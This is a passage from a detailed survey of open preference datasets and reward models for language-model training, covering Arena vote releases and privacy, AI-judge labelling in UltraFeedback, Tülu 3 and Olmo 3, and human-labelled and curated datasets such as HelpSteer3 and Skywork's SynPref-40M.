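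Keeping the votes private doesn't prevent this, because developers with models on the site still receive prompts and samples of votes. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) therefore argues for releasing all the data. That would give small developers and academic groups the same chance as Google, and far more material for building reward models. It would also let everyone tune to the same voters, so a high rating would become even weaker evidence of general quality. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this and thinks it would make people ask whether they care who comes first.

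In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, about 36 times as many as it released for text in July 2025. One of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard.

### Privacy in published conversations

OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset, and few had any reason to include details of their own lives. They could flag personal information in each other's messages, and moderators could delete it before publication.

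Arena's visitors often come with real work or personal questions. The company says in its FAQ that it may share conversations in public datasets and with AI developers, and it advises visitors to leave out anything sensitive. Consent therefore depends on visitors having read and understood that notice. They also can't consent for other people, such as a colleague whose email they paste in for a model to answer.

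Before sharing data, Arena (2026) uses software such as Google's Sensitive Data Protection to remove personal and sensitive information. Such tools are good at finding items with a recognizable form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They have more trouble with facts that identify someone only in combination, like a rare illness, a job title and a small town. The July 2025 dataset makes such combinations easier to find because it includes the earlier turns of each conversation and a code that links all votes from the same session. One session contained 118 votes. If a filter misses something, Arena can correct its own copy but not copies people have already downloaded.

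Conversations also reach some developers outside the public releases. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives prompts as visitors send them, long before anyone prepares a dataset for publication.

The French arena is stricter about what it publishes. When its software detects personal data, *compar:IA* excludes the whole conversation instead of deleting only the detail. This also removes any surrounding clues to the person's identity, but only if the software detected something.

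## UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: labels from AI judges

Most open projects can't afford annotators or a website that attracts millions of votes, so since 2023 many have had a language model judge the answers instead. Lambert explains that this AI feedback can replace human labels or add to them. It also costs very little. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling the comparisons for Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, at about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per comparison. Lambert estimates that Meta paid a little under $6 per comparison for Llama 2.

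### How GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early dataset of this kind, uses 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Four models answered each prompt, picked at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. The pool deliberately included models of different sizes from the same family. Such models tend to write in a similar style even when their answers differ in quality, which makes style a poor guide to quality.

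GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers defined each score, showed GPT-4 all four answers together and asked it to explain its scores. In a separate pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall grade.

The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 across the dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 comparisons, presumably because the rest were ties. When the Tülu 3 developers later compared training on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs with training on every possible pair, the results were about the same on average, though using more prompts did help.

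Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, soon found errors in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had given some answers a harsh critique but an overall grade of 10 out of 10, apparently in place of a 1. Argilla used the average of the four separate scores instead. The prompts also include every question in TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may already have been trained on its questions.

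### Zephyr and its examiner

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant without collecting any human labels. They first fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. From each set of four answers, they took the one with the highest average score as the preferred answer and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always rejecting the worst would have made the pairs easier and less varied. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

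On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. The Llama model was ten times Zephyr's size, and Meta had trained it on its own large collection of human comparisons. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, Zephyr scored slightly lower than the Llama model, 90.6% against 92.7%.

However, GPT-4 graded both tests and had also supplied the training labels. If GPT-4 gave higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers, Zephyr would have learned to write them and scored better on the tests as a result. Zephyr was also much weaker than the leading private models at mathematics and coding, where style matters less. Its lead over Llama 2 on TruthfulQA (57.4 to 44.9) is hard to interpret because some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA.

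### Tülu 3 adds its own model's answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 kept UltraFeedback's procedure but removed the TruthfulQA questions, used newer models to write the answers, and used GPT-4o to score them. For some prompts, it also paired an answer from its own fine-tuned model with one from another model, which made part of the data on-policy. The final sets contain 271,409 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

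Adding on-policy pairs gave better results than using other models' answers alone. The full mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the smaller model and 3.3 on the larger. The developers suspect that the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, learned less from UltraFeedback because most of the dataset's answers came from weaker models.

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B led to a score of 57.2. Training settings mattered far more. The starting model scored 55.7, and training it on the same UltraFeedback data with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length produced scores from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. A comparison between two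 datasets can therefore mislead if the settings suit one of them better.

### Preferring the larger model's answer

Geng and colleagues labelled pairs without a judge. They collected answers to Tülu 3's prompts from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score of an early version of Tülu 3 on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, with answers from stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the small models' answers, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave no better results.

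The preferred answers came from a model about as good as the one in training, so how could it learn from them? Geng and colleagues argue that the gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either, and prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Represent each model as an arrow of length 1, with an ideal model at $\theta^*$, and measure a model's skill $\alpha$ by the cosine of its angle to $\theta^*$. Preferring the stronger teacher $c$ to the weaker teacher $r$ pushes the student in the direction $c - r$, and

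$$(c-r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c-\alpha_r > 0$$

so the push points partly towards the ideal even if the student is already better than both teachers. The rest of the push comes from the teachers' errors. With enough dimensions, these errors rarely line up with the student's own, so a limited amount of training usually helps.

A toy experiment shows how far a model can extrapolate. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six bold headings in an answer to the test prompts. After the researchers trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81 per answer, making nearly every word a heading.

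Ai2 adopted the method for Olmo 3, the family of open models it released in November 2025. Too few open reasoning models existed to fill a pool like UltraFeedback's, so the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to imitate the 32B model's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead to train it to prefer those answers to the 0.6B model's raised the score to 72.9. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, but the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. In a related experiment, the DPO stage still helped after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with models averaging 74.1 with it and 71.9 without it.

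The method doesn't always work. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues took the prompts Ai2 had used for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and generated new answers with several pairs of models. Training on these answers slightly lowered the model's score, on average across the pairs, while the original data, with answers from many models labeled by an AI judge, raised it by 4.8 points.

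| Starting model | Training data | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Answers from many models, labelled by GPT-4o | +5.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | +6.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Imitation of Qwen3 32B | −5.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 32B preferred to 0.6B | +2.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Answers from many models, labelled by an AI judge | +4.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | A larger model preferred to a smaller one, average over several pairs | −0.1 |

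The tests differ between starting models, so only rows for the same model are comparable. Most of the tests have answers a program can check, so the table is weak evidence of which model people would rather use.

Curci and colleagues blame habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points, and guesses when both or neither do, can pick out the preferred answer with accuracy

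$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 40%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the larger model's answer 70% of the time, whatever the answers say. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because every new pair repeats the clue. The clue can exist even when the models' overall shares are similar, if the larger model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for code. In a large pool of models, the same model's answer wins some comparisons and loses others, so its habits partly cancel out, as Cui and colleagues had intended in 2023. Drawing answers from more models helped most of the models Curci and colleagues tested, even without a judge.

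These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs also matched the judged data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Curci and colleagues also found poor results on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, Ai2 used both kinds of pairs and found that each helped.

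### AI labels against human labels

Whether an AI judge can replace human judges depends partly on how often people agree with each other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, allowing ties, so guessing would give 33% agreement. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each of them about 60% of the time, and with their majority 69% of the time. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement on 300 Chinese-language comparisons. Three doctoral students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of them, and GPT-4 agreed with the students on 79% to 89%.

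By this measure, GPT-4 is at least as good as one more student. But agreement on labels is only a proxy. A better test is to train a model on each kind of label and ask people which model they prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using two open human datasets, OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They kept the pairs of answers but had a large language model relabel them, reading each pair in both orders because the order affected its choice. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy.

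People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, effectively a tie. On the harmlessness task, they rated 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone.

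The harmlessness result may be due as much to poor human labels as to good AI labels, given what the audits of HH-RLHF found. The experiment also used small models from 2023 and fairly ordinary requests, so it doesn't show that an AI judge can replace a doctor comparing two diagnoses.

Cui and colleagues also tested how well two reward models predicted human choices. They trained one only on GPT-4's scores and the other on those scores plus three open datasets of human preferences. On WebGPT, a human-labelled set that neither model had trained on, the first was right on 65.1% of comparisons and the second on 65.2%. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the added data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.0%, but Anthropic's data was among the three datasets, so the human labels mainly helped with predicting more labels from the same source.

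A compromise is to have people label only the comparisons where human labels help most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to choose whether a person or a language model should label each pair. The resulting mix produced better reward models than either kind of label alone, and human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites newer theoretical work on using a few good human labels to correct many biased AI labels.

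### Why agreement is not enough

An agreement rate counts every mistake equally, but random mistakes do less damage in training than mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of answer. If a judge matches people on 80% of pairs but picks the worse answer whenever it is longer, a model trained on its labels will learn to write longer answers. A noisy human dataset can therefore be safer to train on than an AI-labelled one with a higher agreement rate.

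The known biases of AI judges are one-sided in this way. Curci and colleagues cite studies showing that length and formatting affect their judgments, and that they favour answers resembling their own. UltraFeedback was exposed to that last bias because GPT-4 scored its own answers along with other models' answers.

Adding more judges is only a partial remedy. In Jin and colleagues' comparisons, six AI judges from different developers agreed with one another 93% of the time on average, and with the students 83%. If every pair had a right answer and all the judges and students made mistakes independently, the students' agreement with each other and with the AI judges would imply about 88% agreement among the AI judges. The actual 93% suggests that the AI judges share some mistakes, though the estimate relies on only three students and some pairs surely have no right answer. The near-identical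 results from Tülu 3's five judges could also mean either that all five were accurate or that they shared the same biases.

Averages can also hide disagreement between GPT-4 and human judges. On 266 pairs, GPT-4 gave Cui and colleagues' models an average win rate of 67%, close to the 64% from human majorities. But GPT-4's figure was 15 points above the human one on one set of prompts and 11 points below it on another. Each set was small, so some of these differences are due to chance. On reasoning tasks, where an expert worked out the correct answers, the human verdicts were closer to the truth than GPT-4's.

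### Terms of use and inherited preferences

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output, including preference labels, to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. It is unclear whether a university's free assistant competes with ChatGPT, or whether the terms bind someone who downloads a dataset another group made. A permissive licence on the dataset doesn't settle this, because the dataset's creators can't waive OpenAI's rights. The uncertainty matters most to companies, which have more to lose in a dispute.

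Open-weight models can avoid the problem if their licences allow this use. The Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3's comparisons have the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no such limit on using their output. Ai2 also removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. But it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write some of the tests for checking code.

A model trained on another model's output or judgements can also pick up habits its developers didn't choose. An early version of Zephyr, trained on conversations from GPT-3.5, would begin answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues filtered out such conversations. Ai2 removed preferred answers in which a model identified itself as another developer's, and dropped fine-tuning examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.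 The developers could filter these habits only because they had noticed them, and a slight preference for hedging or for one side of a moral question would be much harder to notice. With human annotators, a team can at least look for the source of a preference in the instructions or ask the annotators about it.

The leading companies also have to decide how much to rely on human and AI labels, but the mix they use is not public. Their spending on vendors shows that they still buy a great deal of human work, but it doesn't show how much of that work becomes preference labels. Developers of an open project that uses only AI labels therefore can't tell whether they are following the companies' practice.

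### The 2025 audit

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues checked the labels in five popular open datasets, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's. They scored both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the preferred answer got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth contains only code, where a syntax error or missing feature can make the worse answer easy to spot.

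The other 20% to 30% are not all errors, because the reward model makes mistakes too and human annotators often disagree with each other about as often. A second reward model gave similar results, which is reassuring only if the two models don't share biases.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller dataset from all five. They kept pairs with clear prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label and gave the preferred answer a fairly high score. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it averaged with the full Tülu 3 set. The filter had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information and reasoning, raised the average to 56.0.

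The final dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's, and all eight models the team tried scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it. Some of the gain may come from combining five sources rather than from removing bad labels. The researchers published their scores for every pair, so other groups can apply a different filter without scoring the pairs again.

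## HelpSteer and Skywork-Reward: building open reward models

Filtering a dataset with a reward model, as Djuhera and colleagues did, works only as well as the reward model. Two companies have tried to build better ones for public use. NVIDIA, the chip company, paid people to label a fairly small number of comparisons carefully and released the results for free. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, instead gathered 40 million comparisons that other groups had already published, and used a small human-checked set to work out which ones to trust.

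### From ratings to reasons

NVIDIA released its first HelpSteer dataset in November 2023. Annotators rated each answer on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. While other projects were switching to GPT-4 as the judge, NVIDIA kept human annotators but managed them more strictly, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators had to pass a training course and trial assignments, and reviewers checked their work both by hand and with software.

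Some reward models learn to predict the rating an annotator would give an answer, while Bradley–Terry models learn from which of two answers an annotator preferred. No public dataset had both ratings and comparisons for the same answers, so nobody could fairly test which approach was better. In October 2024, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* added comparisons to the ratings in the company's second dataset, along with the annotators' written reasons.

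HelpSteer3-Preference followed in March 2025 with 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as its predecessor. Of these, 18,638 cover general requests, 8,857 cover code, 8,063 are in languages other than English, and 4,918 cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge STEM answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the web but could not use language models.

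Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, or declared both invalid, and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. NVIDIA dropped any pair that at least one annotator had declared invalid. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three scores closest to each other and rounded the result, but dropped the pair if those scores spanned more than two points.

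Suppose five annotators score a pair 2, 2, 3, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour answer B. The closest three scores are 2, 2 and 3, so NVIDIA discards the two that favour A and labels the pair 2 in favour of B. If the closest three were 3, 1 and −1, they would be too far apart, and NVIDIA would drop the pair. If they were 1, 1 and −1, the label would round to a tie. NVIDIA published ties but did not use them to train reward models.

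This procedure removes careless work, but also some real differences of opinion. It inflates the dataset's agreement score as well. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and attribute it partly to the filtering.

The strength of a preference may also depend on which vendor hired the annotator. Scale AI's annotators, who handled English and code, most often called an answer "better". Annotators from another vendor, Translated, handled the other languages and gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues think the vendors may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

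NVIDIA planned from the start to publish the data. It took answers from 17 models whose terms allow commercial use, and signed a contract with the French company Mistral to cover two of them. Some prompts came from conversations that users had shared with ChatGPT, so NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with text from its own pool of models. The dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence and avoids the doubts about OpenAI's terms that surround data labelled by GPT-4. Three to five labels per pair would have cost roughly $700,000 to $1.1 million at the price implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2. NVIDIA probably paid more, because it hired specialists and discarded some of their work.

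### What the reward models scored

NVIDIA tested its reward models on two benchmarks. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model notices mistakes when style favors the wrong answer. For each of its chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the benchmark's makers then introduced an error, sometimes by changing a single word. Each answer comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with headings and lists. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more neatly formatted than the right one. JudgeBench contains right and wrong answers to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Guessing scores 50% on either test. The best published results for reward models had been 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench.

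NVIDIA's main reward models were Bradley–Terry models built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Meta had used the strength of each preference as a margin, but NVIDIA multiplied the loss by it:

$$-m\,\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $m$ is 1, 2 or 3, so a pair in which one answer is much better counts three times as much as a pair in which one is slightly better.

Of these models, one scored highest on RM-Bench (82.4%) and another on JudgeBench (73.7%). The table also includes NVIDIA's previous reward model and shows how well a policy did on Arena Hard after training with each reward model.

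| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (general, STEM and code) | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5% | 68.9% | no result |
| NVIDIA's 2024 reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

Training on the full dataset produced lower scores than training on either the English or the multilingual part alone. One reason may be that the two parts lead models to treat answer length differently. The English and multilingual models picked the right answer about equally often when both answers were short (84.6% and 84.7%), but when the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%.

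A low score can also mean that the annotators' criteria differed from the benchmark's. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons did worse on RM-Bench's coding questions than one trained only on the STEM comparisons. NVIDIA had told annotators to consider comments and coding style, which programmers care about along with correctness, but RM-Bench measures only correctness.

NVIDIA also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Averaging 32 attempts raised their best scores from 84.2% to 85.5% on RM-Bench and from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench. But even a single judgement can take more than 100 times as much computing, which makes them much less practical for reinforcement learning.

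To train policies, NVIDIA again started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and used a reinforcement learning method called RLOO. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, and RLOO rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the average score of the others. The policy trained with the English reward model improved from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard and also made the largest gains on two other chat tests, MT-Bench and WildBench.

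Of the three reward models used to train policies, the multilingual one had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy. Even the 2024 reward model produced a better one, despite scoring almost 12 points lower. The comparison is confounded because each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, and the multilingual policy was then tested mostly in English. Another possible explanation is that AI judges graded the chat tests and shared the English reward model's bias toward long answers.

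### Recycling 40 million comparisons

By 2025, many of the best-known open reward models used the same base model or very similar training data, including 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench, the first standard test for reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blamed the lack of progress mainly on poor preference data. They built SynPref-40M, a collection of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models.

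The first stage began with 80,000 pairs from Skywork's previous dataset. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge it. Annotators used these notes to decide which answer was better. They could consult search engines and leading language models, and had to check facts with a search engine, but made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.

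The team then repeated a cycle eight times. It trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the gold pairs, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had found difficult. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number of similar pairs was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

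where the brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a correct one at 60% confidence brought in four, and one at 90% brought in one. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar gold examples, and the team combined their verdicts.

This stage covered just under a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The team estimated that each label cost 10 to 70 cents, which puts the total at no more than about $80,000. Some of the paper's authors were among the annotators and worked unpaid.

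The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone. It kept a published comparison only if both this model and either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the label. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels this method kept and 92% of its reversals. After this stage, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

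Skywork released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It trained seven on the 26 million pairs, and an experimental eighth also on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It tested them on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RMB and two parts of the PPE benchmark, one based on Arena votes and the other on questions with known answers. The best of the seven averaged 85.8%, and the experimental model averaged 88.6%. The strongest earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

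Skywork's best regular model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter models. But the version built on Qwen3 8B scored 82.6% and 73.4%, about the same as the best scores from those NVIDIA models. Both versions are about the same size and were trained on the same pairs, so Skywork's lead can't come entirely from the data.

### Separating size from curation

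Liu and colleagues used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to test how much the filtering mattered. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
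| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million more unfiltered pairs in the second stage barely improved performance. But about 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the collection, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

The team also trained reward models on popular public datasets one at a time. The model trained on UltraFeedback averaged 68.8, the one trained on HelpSteer3 68.2, and the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena conversations 61.7. Combining all the datasets gave an average of 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset. These averages depend heavily on what the benchmarks measure. The Arena data gave the best result of any dataset at predicting Arena voters' choices, but did poorly on most other tests.

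Human labels helped most when annotators had tools. In a separate test, a reward model scored 71.0 before any new labelling. Its score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the language models' notes, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models.

People and AI therefore produced Skywork's gold labels together, whereas NVIDIA barred its annotators from using language models. Skywork's labels are also closer to checked assessments than to personal preferences, which suits benchmarks based mostly on correctness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that giving annotators fixed guidelines for each pair may leave out minority preferences.

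### Do higher scores produce better policies?

People usually use a reward model to improve another model, so a benchmark is useful only if it predicts that improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a more encouraging link between benchmark scores and performance, but for picking the best of several answers to mathematics and coding questions.

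*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to check that the reward model doesn't strongly favour one of them.

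For the best-of-$n$ test, an early version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same early version of Tülu 3 with PPO. That version averaged 54.1 on nine tests before the PPO training, and the version Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same comparisons averaged 60.3. The table shows six of the runs.

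| Reward model's starting point | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

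The benchmark identified very bad reward models. But among the nine reward models that started from Tülu 3, learned from its comparisons and scored above about 50 on the benchmark, a higher score didn't consistently lead to a better policy. Their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the experiment barely improved the policy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They define lineage narrowly, so Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training. Reward models also tended to rank their own starting model's answers higher than other reward models did. This might contribute to the problem with mismatched lineages, but the experiment didn't test it.

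The evidence for the lineage rule is thin. It comes from three mismatched reward models, one policy and one training method, although the gap remained when the team changed the KL penalty. Skywork's experiments also include a counterexample, in which a mismatched reward model worked well. Training with Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on four chat tests from 34.3 to 52.3, above the 51.2 for Qwen's official assistant. Training with a reward model built on Qwen3 4B raised it to 50.2, but that reward model was half the size, so the comparison isn't a fair test of lineage.

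### How long comparisons stay useful

Lambert, one of Malik's co-authors, cites these experiments as evidence that on-policy comparisons work better than popular datasets with answers from many models. This is a serious objection to open preference data, since new models would quickly make any published comparisons outdated. But the experiments support only the weaker conclusion that the finished reward model didn't suit a different policy, while the comparisons were still useful. In two of the setups, the reward models learned from the same Tülu comparisons but started from different models. The policy scored 56.4 with the Llama-based reward model and about 60 with the Tülu-based ones.

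The reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons are more relevant to the objection. They started from Tülu 3, but the policies trained with them reached only 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the reward model's training data and those used for PPO. Tülu's comparisons also include answers from Tülu's own model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. Mixing Skywork's comparisons with Tülu's didn't hurt performance.

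HelpSteer3 is evidence that off-policy comparisons can still be valuable. None of the 17 models that wrote its answers was a Llama model, yet a reward model trained on those answers greatly improved Llama 3.3. NVIDIA didn't collect a matching set of comparisons between Llama's own answers, so nobody knows how much better on-policy data would have been.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from their own starting model, instead of using the finished one. This requires the original training data. Anyone can train on HelpSteer3, but Liu and colleagues list only the eight reward models among their releases, not SynPref-40M. Another group could download many of the same public sources, but would still need its own gold labels to filter them.

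When the answers in HelpSteer3 become outdated, a developer can still give its prompts to a new model and have people judge the new answers by NVIDIA's published guidelines. Skywork's filtering method would also work on future comparisons. Prompts become outdated too, though more slowly than answers. For example, HelpSteer3's code and multilingual prompts date from before April 2023, when people asked less of their assistants.

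Old labels can also help to train new kinds of reward model. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 109,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, Skywork's earlier dataset and two collections on mathematics and code. They used a much newer model, Qwen3.5, to list the important differences between the answers in each pair and choose the better one. They kept its analysis only when its choice matched the original label, then used these analyses to train smaller models to reason the same way before judging. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues say it surpasses all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out newer models from NVIDIA and Skywork, several of which score higher.

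HelpSteer3 includes its comparisons, annotator guidelines, vendors' names and filtering rules, and Lambert counts NVIDIA's datasets among the largest recent releases of human preferences. But Lambert pointed out in 2026 that no open model has come with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HelpSteer3 doesn't change that, because it records one round of judgements, mostly on other companies' models. No public dataset covers every round of data collection for a leading assistant, so outsiders can't see how annotators' choices changed as the assistant improved, or which labels shaped the final model.

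## PRISM and Community Alignment: whose preferences are recorded

NVIDIA discarded some real differences of opinion along with careless work when it produced one label for each pair of answers in HelpSteer3. The open datasets PRISM and Community Alignment instead record who made each choice.

### How a minority disappears

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all their labels scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores are the same whoever is asking, so A counts as better for everyone, including the 40% who prefer B. The small gap still reflects the annotators' disagreement. If the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, that information is lost. A is then preferred in every recorded comparison, and training pushes the two scores as far apart as it can, just as it would if every annotator had chosen A.

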